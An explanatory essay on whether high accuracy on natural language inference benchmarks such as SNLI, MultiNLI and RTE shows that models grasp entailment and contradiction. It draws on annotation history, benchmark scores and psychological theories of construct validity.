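# Does high accuracy on natural language inference benchmarks show that models have learned entailment and contradiction?

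## The inference task and its benchmarks

In natural language inference (NLI), a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis follows from the premise, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if neither is true. Researchers have used the task since the 1990s to measure how well programs understand language, reasoning that anyone who understands a sentence knows what follows from it. The better programs now match the human label on about 90% of the items in the best-known test sets. Researchers disagree about whether these programs have learned what entailment and contradiction are or have learned patterns that happen to predict the labels.

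*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an item that illustrates the format. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The hypothesis "There are at least three people on a loading dock" is labeled entailment, since one woman and two men make three. A second hypothesis, "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", is neutral because the premise gives no motive. A third, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks", is labeled contradiction. This last label relies on an ordinary reader's assumption that selling involves money, since a seller could be handing out free samples.

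In logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every possible situation in which the premise is true. The benchmarks use a looser relation, textual entailment, which holds when a typical reader of the premise would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Researchers still dispute how loose this relation is and whether the three labels have a consistent logic at all. The task's older name, "recognizing textual entailment" (RTE), comes from this looser relation, and Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, notes that many papers treat it as a synonym for "natural language inference".

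### Four datasets

Linguists wrote FraCaS, the oldest of the main datasets, by hand between December 1993 and January 1996 with European Union funding. Nearly all of its 346 problems consist of one or more statements followed by a question whose answer is yes, no or don't know. In one problem, the statement is "Smith knew that ITEL had won the contract in 1992" and the question is whether ITEL won the contract in 1992. Poliak lists the nine phenomena that the problems cover, including quantifiers ("every", "most"), plurals, comparatives and temporal reference.

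FraCaS is systematic, but it is far too small to train a modern system on, and its answers come from experts. In *An overview of Natural Language Inference Data Collection*, Chatzikyriakidis, Cooper and colleagues gave 46 people, mostly university employees, 15 of the problems. The participants largely agreed with the experts when the official answer was yes or no. Their answers varied more on the "don't know" problems, where some answered yes, possibly because they drew on background knowledge.

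The RTE challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2005, used sentence pairs from applied work. The pairs in the first challenge came from seven tasks, including question answering, machine translation and information retrieval. In a typical pair, the premise is that a team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries, which entails the hypothesis that the team interviewed more than 60,000 adults there. Annotators were instructed to accept an inference that was very probable, even if it was not certain.

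The RTE challenges at first used only two labels, entailed and not entailed. "Capital punishment is a deterrent to crime" therefore counted as not entailed by a premise calling it a catalyst for more crime, though most people would call the two contradictory. The organisers introduced the three-way division with the fourth challenge, in 2008. These sets were also small, with fewer than a thousand pairs each by Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues' count. Most modern "RTE" scores are for a two-label dataset that merges four of the challenges and is part of GLUE, a popular suite of nine language tasks.

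*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) to address two problems, size and reference. Reference matters because the correct label can depend on whether two sentences are about the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they describe the same event, but the pair is neutral if they describe different boats. Always assuming a shared event doesn't solve the problem, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict one about somebody's lunch. SNLI instead tied each pair to a single scene. Its premises were photo captions from Flickr30k, and each hypothesis had to describe the same photo as its premise.

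About 2,500 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk wrote the hypotheses. The instructions matter for much of the later criticism. A worker saw a caption but never the photo, and had to write three new captions, using only the given caption and general knowledge of the world:

- one that is definitely a true description of the photo,
- one that might be a true description,
- one that is definitely a false description.

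In the instructions' example, the caption describes two dogs running through a field, and a worker could write "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The instructions explained that the couch sentence is definitely false because the dogs cannot be running and sitting at once.

For each caption, workers quickly wrote three sentences, each to fit a given label, rather than judging finished pairs. Their habits left traces in the wording, which researchers call annotation artifacts. Workers were also allowed to use world knowledge, so many pairs depend on it. *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited* (Bowman, 2016) reports a hand count of 100 random test pairs, 47 of which require commonsense knowledge, such as knowing that people make snow angels by playing in snow. Bowman also points out that the workers were not experts and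 had no annotation manual, so the labels record their intuitions about meaning.

The result was 570,152 pairs. For about a tenth of them, including all the test items, four more workers each chose a label. If at least three of the five people, counting the author, chose the same label, it became the *gold label*, the one that counts as correct. About 2% of the checked pairs had no such majority and are excluded from evaluations. All five people agreed on 58% of the checked pairs. Agreement was weakest for neutral, as in the small FraCaS experiment. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. Most of the training pairs were not checked and have only the label their author intended.

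Photo captions describe visible scenes and rarely involve time, belief or possibility. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore repeated the exercise with ten genres, including telephone conversations, fiction, travel guides, government documents and the report of the 9/11 commission. Their Multi-Genre corpus (MultiNLI or MNLI) has 433,000 pairs. The instructions changed little. For most of the written non-fiction, a worker read a line of text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation or event in it, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

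The pairs are harder to label than those based on captions. With the premise "I am a lacto-vegetarian", the hypothesis "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy" has the gold label neutral, though one of the five annotators chose entailment. Agreement was still about as high as for SNLI. Individual labels matched the gold label 88.7% of the time, compared with 89.0% for SNLI.

Only five of the ten genres appear in MultiNLI's training data. The *matched* test set covers those five, and the *mismatched* test set covers the other five, so researchers can measure how well a system handles unfamiliar kinds of text. The difference in accuracy has been small. The strongest system in the original paper, a neural network called ESIM, scored 72.3% on matched and 72.1% on mismatched items. The similar scores are weaker evidence of generality than they seem, because workers wrote the hypotheses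 for all ten genres under nearly the same instructions.

### Fine-tuning, prompting and held-out accuracy

Almost every recent system starts from a *pretrained model*, a neural network already trained on a very large amount of ordinary text, typically to predict missing words or the next word. This stage needs no labeled data. What the network learns is stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. BERT, which Google released in 2018, was the first such model to become a standard tool for NLI.

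*Fine-tuning* is one of two ways to get NLI labels from a pretrained model. It continues the model's training on labelled pairs. The model takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts a label, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct label more probable. On MultiNLI, the model trains on about 393,000 pairs, usually going through them several times.

BERT's score depended heavily on the amount of training data. In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) fine-tuned its larger version on fewer examples, and accuracy on the matched test set fell from 86.7% to 76.4% with 5,000 pairs and to 61.8% with 500. Their human annotators had only short instructions and 20 practice items. These results are consistent with BERT being slow to learn the concept, but also with it needing many examples to learn the conventions of one particular dataset.

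*Prompting* does not change the model's weights. The user gives the model a written instruction, for instance to answer with one of the three label words, followed by the premise and the hypothesis. A *zero-shot* prompt contains nothing else, while a *few-shot* prompt also includes some solved examples. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) prompted six Llama and Mistral models that had only gone through pretraining. Without examples, the models did poorly on nearly all the benchmarks. A single example helped a great deal, and adding more than three or four brought only marginal gains. The first example probably helped more by showing the model the answer format than by teaching it anything about inference. "Zero-shot" describes only the prompt, so the model may still have seen NLI items, or even the benchmark itself, in its pretraining text.

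Under either method, the usual measure is accuracy on a *held-out* test set, which is the share of items set aside before training on which the model's label matches the gold label. In SNLI and MultiNLI, no premise occurs in both the training and test portions, so a fine-tuned model cannot score by remembering premises from its training pairs. But the test items come from the same collection effort as the training items, so any habit of the workers that helps a model predict labels in the training portion will also help in the test portion. A high score shows that a model can predict the majority vote on new items of the kind it trained on.

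### Scores from 2015 to 2026

Random guessing among three labels gives about 33% accuracy. Williams and colleagues report that always choosing the most frequent label gives 34.3% on SNLI and 36.5% on the matched MultiNLI set.

Human accuracy is harder to estimate. The 89.0% agreement on SNLI, which writers sometimes take as the figure to beat, compares one person's vote with a majority that includes that vote. Nangia and Bowman made a better estimate for MultiNLI by collecting five new votes on each of 500 test items and comparing the majority with the gold label. The two agreed on 92.0% of matched items and 92.8% of mismatched items. Nangia and Bowman call this estimate conservative because their annotators had so little training. On matched items where all five new annotators agreed, people scored 98.5% and BERT 96.4%, so a good part of the errors made by both people and BERT were on items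 where annotators disagreed.

The best published accuracy on SNLI rose by more than 16 percentage points between 2015 and 2024. In 2015, Bowman and colleagues reported 77.6% for a neural network and 78.2% for a simpler classifier that used word and word-pair features. The record was 86.1% by January 2016. The Stanford NLP Group's web page *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, which collects published results, lists the first fine-tuned pretrained transformer at 89.9% in 2018. The transformer is the network design behind BERT and nearly all later language models. *StructBERT* (2019) reports 90.8% for BERT itself, and the Stanford page lists 93.1% in 2021 for a system built on RoBERTa, a more heavily trained successor of BERT. The highest score from this period is 94.7%, from 2024, for a version of Google's T5 model with extra training on synthetic data. *Don't Learn, Ground*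 (2025) cites it as the state of the art.

MultiNLI scores rose faster. ESIM scored 72.3% in 2017 and BERT scored 86.7% in 2018. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) gives 90.2% for RoBERTa and 92.2% for T5, both from 2019. Fine-tuned models thus matched the human estimate within about two years of the dataset's release.

Scores have stayed roughly there. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026), a fine-tuned RoBERTa scores 93.1% on SNLI and 90.6% on MultiNLI. In *Atomic-SNLI*, Huang (2026) measured 92.4% on SNLI for a ready-made classifier based on DeBERTa, a later model of the same type. People match the gold labels only nine times in ten, so scores may have little room to rise.

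Published results are less complete for prompted models, since their developers mostly stopped reporting NLI results. Madaan and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-3 was the only major large language model whose release paper had included any. The newest measurements come from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), which tested eight models with zero-shot prompts in November 2026, alongside a fine-tuned version of the smaller RoBERTa model. The RTE column reports results on the two-label GLUE version, where guessing gives 50%.

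| Model | Method | MultiNLI, matched (%) | RTE (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa-base | fine-tuned | 87.8 | 70.8 |
| OLMo 3 32B | prompted | 89.3 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | prompted | 88.9 | 91.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | prompted | 88.8 | 87.0 |
| GPT-4o | prompted | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | prompted | 80.7 | 85.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | prompted | 74.2 | 88.5 |
| Grok 4.7 (first 400 items per task) | prompted, reasons before answering | 71.8 | 88.8 |
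| Muse Glimmer 30B | prompted | 67.2 | 80.9 |

Without any labelled examples in the prompt, the best prompted models now match a fine-tuned model on MultiNLI and do far better than it on RTE, which has only about 2,500 pairs for fine-tuning. Oddly, a model with 7 billion parameters beats Grok 4.7 by 17 points on MultiNLI but scores slightly below it on RTE. Part of the explanation is that some models favour certain labels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 52% of the MultiNLI items, although each label is correct for only about a third of them, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute Muse Glimmer's low score to this kind of bias.

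## From a high score to a claim about a concept

People who pick the right label for a pair of sentences usually do so by understanding both. The case for crediting a model with the same ability starts from the view that drawing inferences is part of understanding. In 1996 Cooper and colleagues, of the FraCaS project, called the ability to draw inferences "centrally constitutive" of semantic competence, the ability to understand sentences. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues quote the passage with approval. If this is right, a good inference test measures part of understanding itself rather than a symptom of it. Bowman and colleagues had a related reason for building SNLI. They regard entailment and contradiction as central to meaning at every level, from single words to entire texts.

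*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak et al., 2018) cites a suggestion by the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg that solving NLI perfectly would take human-level understanding of language. But Goldberg was talking about a perfect solution to the whole task, and 93% accuracy on one dataset is much less than that.

Still, crude methods don't reach 93%. A classifier that Bowman and colleagues tried in 2015 compared the two sentences only by single words and scored 71.6% on SNLI. Nobody would say it had learned what a contradiction is. Later models score about 20 points higher on sentences they have not seen, and either a grasp of entailment or a better collection of cues would explain the difference.

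### The argument in four premises

The step from score to concept is easier to examine as an explicit argument:

1. The labels stand for entailment and contradiction.
2. The model reached its score by tracking what the labels stand for.
3. The rule it learned holds beyond the benchmark.
4. A system that follows the rule that widely has the concept.

If all four are true, a high-scoring model has learned entailment and contradiction. Different evidence would refute each of them.

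Premise 1 is false if the gold labels do not follow a single relation. Suppose some workers assumed that two sentences about a sinking boat described the same boat, and other workers did not. The labels would then mix two relations, and a model that predicted them perfectly would have learned the mixture. If the labels follow a single relation that is looser than logical entailment, the problem is milder, but the argument could show at most that the model grasps that relation.

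To refute premise 2, a researcher could change the relation between the sentences and leave the suspected cue in place. In the SNLI instructions, "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a caption about two dogs running through a field. If the caption becomes "Two dogs are sitting on a sofa", the correct label changes to entailment. A model that still answers "contradiction" across many such pairs is reacting to the hypothesis alone. Poliak and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the hypothesis, and it got 69% on SNLI. A model could therefore earn much of its score from cues in the data without comparing the sentences, but finding those cues doesn't show that a particular model relies on them.

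Systematic errors on items from another source would count against premise 3, if the labels mean the same thing there. For example, a model might label concrete scenes well but go wrong whenever the label depends on "most" or on the order of two events. Scattered errors would not be enough, since people make those too.

Premise 4 is a philosophical claim, and a counterexample would refute it. Suppose a program looks up its answers in an enormous table that lists the correct label for every pair of English sentences up to 50 words long. The program would follow the rule across as wide a range of cases as any practical test could check, yet most people would hesitate to say that it has the concept of contradiction. Philosophers disagree about what it lacks.

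A model can generalize (premise 3) without tracking the right relation (premise 2), or do the reverse. A model that relies on the habits of SNLI's workers could also do well on MultiNLI, because the workers' instructions were so similar. Conversely, a model could track the real relation between sentences about dogs and couches but fail on a sentence about a contract.

### Construct validity

Psychologists have the same problem with tests of anxiety or intelligence, because nobody can observe a person's anxiety directly to check the score. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) calls such a property a *construct*, an attribute that researchers postulate in people and assume test performance reflects. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of its construct. Cronbach and Meehl say researchers must investigate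 it whenever they accept no outside criterion or set of tasks as fully defining the quality they want to measure.

Cronbach and Meehl's main example is an imaginary test X. Scores on it correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relationship.) That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating, but someone who says the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address other explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Cronbach and Meehl therefore add that test X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

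Held-out accuracy on MultiNLI is enough for anyone who only wants to predict more MultiNLI labels, just as a test's correlation with sweating is enough for anyone who only wants to predict sweating. The claim that a model grasps entailment is about a construct, so it also needs the other kinds of findings. As Cronbach and Meehl put it, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same 93% accuracy can therefore be good evidence that a model will predict more MultiNLI labels correctly but poor evidence that it grasps entailment.

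They also explain why two careful people can draw opposite conclusions from the same results. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the first that it does not. NLI has a similar split. The inference that the woman selling bamboo sticks takes money for them is a good textual entailment but is not logically valid.

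Another example, from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen, concerns coaching. A test is a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching that raises pupils' scores also improves their schoolwork, and a poor measure if the coaching raises only their scores. Fine-tuning is an intensive form of coaching, so one could check whether a fine-tuned model also gets better at other tasks that depend on inference, such as noticing that a summary contradicts the article it summarizes.

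### Convergent and discriminant evidence

The example of test X relies mostly on two kinds of evidence. Campbell and Fiske (1959) gave them their standard form in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. *Convergent evidence* is agreement between different ways of measuring the same construct. *Discriminant evidence* is a lack of close agreement with measures of other constructs.

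Convergent evidence has to come from different methods. Campbell and Fiske treat agreement between two very similar methods as *reliability*, which means only that the measurement is repeatable. By this standard, the near-identical scores on MultiNLI's matched and mismatched test sets are closer to evidence of reliability than of validity, since the two sets differ in little but genre.

RTE is a better comparison because its pairs came from applied work such as question answering. If both benchmarks measure a grasp of entailment, models that do well on one should do well on the other. Across the eight prompted models in the table above, the two accuracies have a positive correlation of about 0.46. With only eight models, a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance, and some models' preference for certain labels makes it even harder to interpret.

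Researchers often overlook discriminant evidence because a high correlation looks encouraging. Campbell and Fiske's classic case is a 1930s test of "social intelligence". Three of its parts correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the part of a general mental alertness test that used the same kind of task. The results gave no reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

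An NLI benchmark could fail in the same way. "The dog chased the man" and "The man chased the dog" have the same words and topic, but neither entails the other. If models' NLI scores correlated as strongly with their scores on a topic similarity test as with their scores on another entailment test, we would have no reason to conclude that the higher-scoring models had learned entailment in particular.

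### Missing parts and irrelevant influences

In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), Messick names two main threats to construct validity. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test leaves out important parts of the construct. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something other than the construct affects the scores. Messick thinks every test suffers from both to some degree.

SNLI's sentences describe photographs, so they leave out a great deal. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues ask what image could go with the caption "all men are human". General statements like this are standard in logic, but a model could score perfectly on SNLI without handling them. FraCaS is broader but also has gaps. Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues point out that it includes "Smith knew that ITEL had won the contract", which implies that ITEL won, but not "Smith did not know that ITEL had won the contract",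 which implies the same thing.

Irrelevant influences can raise or lower a score, so a low score needs as much interpretation as a high one. Messick uses the term *construct-irrelevant easiness* for cases where stray clues let people answer correctly without the ability being tested, or where they already know the test material. The wording habits of SNLI's workers provide such clues, and a prompted model has the second advantage if its pretraining data included the test items. *Construct-irrelevant difficulty* lowers scores, and it probably affected the prompted models that did poorly until they were given one solved example.

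What counts as irrelevant is not always obvious. In Messick's example, skill in communicating mathematical ideas is a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge but part of the broader ability that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. World knowledge has the same double role in NLI. Knowing that people make snow angels by playing in snow is an irrelevant help to someone studying logical entailment, but part of the construct to someone studying what a typical reader would infer. Poliak and colleagues instead distinguish background knowledge about the world, which may be a legitimate part of understanding language, from learned quirks of a dataset, which probably are not.

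### Recent work on LLM benchmarks

These ideas reached research on large language models (LLMs) late. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced LLM benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They searched 46,114 articles by keyword and used a language model to discard unsuitable ones. Then 29 experts read the rest and recorded what each benchmark was supposed to measure, how it did so and what the article claimed about the results.

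| Practice | Share of articles |
| --- | --- |
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares it with similar benchmarks | 35.2% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The experts judged 47.8% of the definitions given in the articles to be contested. Only about a third of the articles compared their benchmark with similar ones, as convergent evidence requires. These percentages are somewhat rough because two experts who read the same article often disagreed. On the 46 articles with two readers, average agreement was 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

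SNLI and MultiNLI are too old to be in the review, and in some respects they do better than the typical benchmark in it. Their creators published the exact instructions to workers and measured how often annotators agreed. But Bean and colleagues also recommend measuring "only the phenomenon", checking for contamination, and studying whether errors come from the intended ability or from something else. The first NLI datasets came with little of this. Bean and colleagues' comment on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, would also apply to NLI. They consider GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics but ask for more clarity when people extend the claim to logical reasoning.

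Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to put numbers on convergent and discriminant validity. The starting point is the *latent factor model*, a standard tool in intelligence research:

x = Lf + e

x is the list of one model's scores on all the tests, and f is the list of its levels on a few hidden abilities, called factors. L is a table of weights, or *loadings*, for how strongly each test depends on each factor, and e is whatever is left over, including quirks of single tests. A computer is given only the scores and estimates the rest from how the scores vary together across many models. If two tests measure the same ability, both should have high loadings on the same factor (convergent validity). A test of something else should have a lower loading on that factor (discriminant validity).

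Kearns applied this to 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems. Scores on nearly all the tasks correlated with one another, at 0.64 on average. The ordinary latent factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the factors explained and tended to be higher in larger models. Kearns regards this factor as a proxy for model size. Larger models tend to do better on most tasks, so a high score on one test may be weak evidence of any specific ability.

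Kearns's alternative, the *structured capabilities model*, lets model size influence the hidden abilities directly. It also replaces the straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, since scores cannot go below guessing or above 100%. Three substantial factors then replace the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variation. Kearns attributes this to including size, but a version in the thesis with the S-shaped curve and without size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), which suggests that size is not the reason. The evidence that the new model predicts better is also weak. Its average error on tasks left out of the fitting was lower than its main rival's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64).

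None of the 19 tasks is a standard NLI benchmark. The closest is probably "Formal fallacies", which asks whether an argument is deductively valid. It shared a factor with tasks such as detecting sarcasm and recognizing humorous changes to names, which had the strongest loadings. Kearns derived the factors from the data rather than testing a theory about them, so this doesn't show that valid inference and sarcasm detection are one ability in language models. But it illustrates how hard it is to get discriminant evidence. For NLI, researchers would need to give models several entailment tests in different formats and several tests of other abilities, and find a factor that the entailment tests share and the others mostly don't.

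Even that would be a finding about differences between models. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a factor that explains why some people score higher than others need not describe a process inside any one of them. Kearns makes no causal claim, but suggests that experiments on models' internal circuits could support one.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, thinks that researchers should begin with theory. A *nomological network*, in Cronbach and Meehl's term, is the system of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to things that people can observe. They held that saying what something is means stating the laws in which it occurs. Freiesleben turns this into a procedure:

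- State how the ability relates to specific tasks and to other abilities.
- Build and check a benchmark for each task.
- Test whether the scores of many models correlate as the theory predicts.
- Where they do not, revise either the benchmarks or the theory.

Language models suit this procedure better than people do, because a researcher can easily give the same model hundreds of tests. The last step is difficult because, as Cronbach and Meehl note, a failed prediction can mean that the test does not measure the construct, that the theory is wrong, or that the experiment was flawed. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

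Logic already provides some of the laws of entailment, such as that if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. This gives entailment an advantage over vaguer constructs like "reasoning", for which Freiesleben has to borrow a theory of human intelligence. The advantage is smaller for textual entailment, because two steps that are each very likely can lead to a conclusion that isn't.

### Whether the construct has to exist in the model

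Even if NLI scores did fit such a network, that would not be enough to show that they measure a grasp of entailment, according to the account of validity that Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) give in *The Concept of Validity*. They hold that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer is valid because temperature is real and makes the mercury rise. On this view, NLI accuracy is a valid measure only if a grasp of entailment really exists in the models and having more of it makes them score higher. BERT's improvement with more training pairs, for instance, would have to come from a growing grasp of entailment.

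Freiesleben considers this too demanding for language models. He argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling facts about Paris or adding numbers. A strict follower of Borsboom could agree and conclude that nobody should speak of measuring abilities in language models. Freiesleben rejects that conclusion because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. For NLI, though, researchers have to show that such words are useful. If a model scores high but fails on entailments outside the benchmark, "grasps entailment" is a bad description of it, even for someone who only wants to predict its behavior.

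Messick and the measurement theorist Michael Kane hold instead that validity is a property of a score's interpretation. They ask whether the evidence justifies a particular conclusion or use, and leave aside whether the construct is real. Freiesleben objects that this gives researchers little help in saying what a complex construct is.

Borsboom replies to the network view that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben concedes that a good fit does not prove a cause. But a real ability behind the scores should produce the predicted correlations, so their absence would count against its existence. Even without such an ability, a good fit gives some justification for using the psychological word.

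Much of the dispute over NLI can proceed without settling this. Premise 2 is a causal claim about which features of the sentences lead the model to its answer. Researchers can test it without examining the model's internals, by changing an item's premise and checking whether the predicted label changes. The two sides would disagree about a model that passed every such test but relied on thousands of separate tricks, each for a narrow kind of sentence pair. On the network view, its scores could still be a valid measure of a grasp of entailment, but on Borsboom's view they could be valid only if the tricks together amounted to a single attribute that caused the scores.

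## What the labels mean

Premise 1 of the argument says that the labels stand for entailment and contradiction. Logic has exact definitions of both. If *a* is the premise and *b* the hypothesis, the three labels would mean the following:

- *Entailment*: *a* entails *b*. In every possible situation in which *a* is true, *b* is true too.
- *Contradiction*: *a* entails not-*b*. In every possible situation in which *a* is true, *b* is false.
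- *Neutral*: neither. *a* could be true with *b* true, and it could be true with *b* false.

Exactly one label fits any pair whose premise could be true. A premise that could not be true, such as that Oswego both is and is not the capital of New York, entails every hypothesis, because no situation makes the premise true and the hypothesis false. Contradiction is also symmetric, meaning that if *a* rules out *b*, then *b* rules out *a*. The labels can also be read in terms of what is possible or necessary, but those readings matter mainly for whether a model's answers are consistent with one another.

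### Where logical and textual entailment differ

The benchmarks' looser relation, textual entailment, goes back to Ido Dagan and colleagues, who organized the first RTE challenge in 2005. They defined it by what a typical reader would infer is most likely true, assuming the reader understands the language normally and has common background knowledge.

*Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives a pair for which the two definitions give different labels. The premise is "Most of the passengers in the crash last year survived" and the hypothesis is "Some of the passengers died in the crash." If all 100 passengers survived, the hypothesis is false but the premise is still true, because most of them survived. If 90 survived and ten died, both are true. The logical label is therefore neutral. But a typical reader assumes that a writer who knew everyone had survived would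 have said so, and infers that some passengers died. By Dagan's definition, the label is therefore entailment.

The definitions can also disagree in the other direction. If 30 people died in a train accident, it follows logically that 27 people died. Yet the guidelines for the fifth RTE challenge use almost the same pair as an example of a hypothesis that does not follow. Korman and colleagues presume that the organizers read "27 people died" as "only 27 people died", as most people would.

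The logical definition also excludes inferences that rely on geographical facts. "There are Algerians in Paris" does not logically entail "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could have belonged to another country. But the RTE challenges were meant to help with search and similar applications, and a search engine that could not make this inference would not be very useful.

### Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch against Manning

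In *Local Textual Inference*, Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005) objected almost at once that the looser definition lumps together inferences that work in different ways. They distinguished three kinds that depend on the text itself and a fourth, less clearly defined kind that depends on world knowledge.

| Kind | Text | Inference | How it behaves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | Bill murdered John | Bill killed John | Follows from what the words mean |
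| Conventional implicature, or presupposition | Kerry realized that Bush was right | Bush was right | Also follows from "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" |
| Conversational implicature | I had the time to read your paper | I read your paper | The writer can cancel it by adding "but I decided to go play tennis instead" |
| World knowledge | Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad | Tony Hall arrived in Iraq | Depends on a fact that the text does not mention |

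Zaenen and colleagues were willing to allow all of these in the task. They would even have kept common conversational implicatures, like the one about the passengers, as long as nothing in the sentence cancelled them. But they wanted a more developed task to mark implicatures separately, and wanted the organizers to state how much world knowledge a system may use.

Zaenen and colleagues supported this with items from the first challenge's development set. In one, the premise is that hippos quite often come into conflict with people, and the official answer is that a hippo attack on a human follows. They objected that a conflict need not be an attack. In another, the premise is that green cards are becoming more difficult to obtain, and the official answer is that they are now difficult to obtain, but something can become harder and still be easy. In a third, a statement attributed to al Qaida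 says that the group kidnapped an American in Riyadh, and the official answer is that the kidnapping happened.

Two other items matter more for premise 1, because they seem to apply different standards. In one, a system has to know that "BSE" in a passage about mad cow disease stands for "bovine spongiform encephalopathy" to get the official answer. In the other, a passage mentions Kurt Cobain of Nirvana and his "Teen Spirit", and the official answer is that "Smells Like Teen Spirit" being a Nirvana song does not follow. Zaenen and colleagues asked why a system may use outside knowledge about the disease but not about the song. If the reason is that the typical reader knows more about mad cow disease than about Nirvana, then the correct label depends on a guess about what people know.

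*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) describes a 2006 exchange in which Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, opposed telling annotators which inferences are legitimate. He wanted a task that comes naturally to untrained people, and thought language technology should model the inferences people make in practice, including implicatures. The abstract of his April 2006 talk, *Robust Textual Inference*, likewise describes the task as drawing conclusions "as a human would", with whatever common sense is necessary.

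In practice, Manning's view prevailed. He helped create SNLI, whose workers had short instructions and no annotation manual, and MultiNLI followed the same approach. The labels therefore record something real about how people read, but each one covers all the kinds of inference in the table. A model that is very good at world knowledge and poor at presupposition could get the same score as a model with the opposite strengths, and the labels would not show the difference.

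### Problems with the typical reader

Korman and colleagues agree with Dagan that the definition should involve a reader, but they think his version gives wrong answers. They repair it through a series of counterexamples:

- A person who reads "Lions are dangerous" would infer "I am reading something right now", which has nothing to do with lions. The reader must therefore infer the hypothesis from the text, not from the act of reading it.
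- From "All your base are belong to us", readers infer that the author is not a native English speaker. They infer this from the grammar, so the definition should refer to what the sentence asserts.
- "Charles was enjoying a relaxing bath" entails that Charles does not have ablutophobia, an extreme fear of bathing. Hardly any reader would think of this. It should be enough that a reader would be *justified* in inferring it.
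- "John entered a million-ticket raffle" makes it most probably true that John lost, but the text leaves open who won. The words "most probably" therefore have to go.

They therefore define a text as entailing a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically be justified in inferring what the hypothesis asserts from what the text asserts.

John's chance of losing the raffle is 999,999 in a million. Readers can hardly be that sure that someone died in the crash, yet Korman and colleagues accept the crash pair and reject the raffle pair. If they are right, no probability cutoff, however strict, would define textual entailment. That conflicts with the RTE instructions, which told annotators to accept very probable inferences.

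Korman and colleagues' final definition also makes entailment relative to a group of readers, so the same pair of sentences can have different correct labels for different groups. For example, a chemist who reads that ferrous sulfate heptahydrate is green may infer that FeSO₄·7H₂O is green, since these are two names for one compound, but most people could not.

Textual entailment is also not transitive, so it cannot always be chained the way logical entailment can. Korman and colleagues give the example of a difficult theorem proved from simple axioms in at least 100 steps, each of which follows trivially from the one before. Any reader would be justified in taking each single step, so each line textually entails the next. If the relation were transitive, the axioms would textually entail the theorem. But a person who has read only the axioms is not justified in inferring the theorem, because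 they do not have the proof that would justify it.

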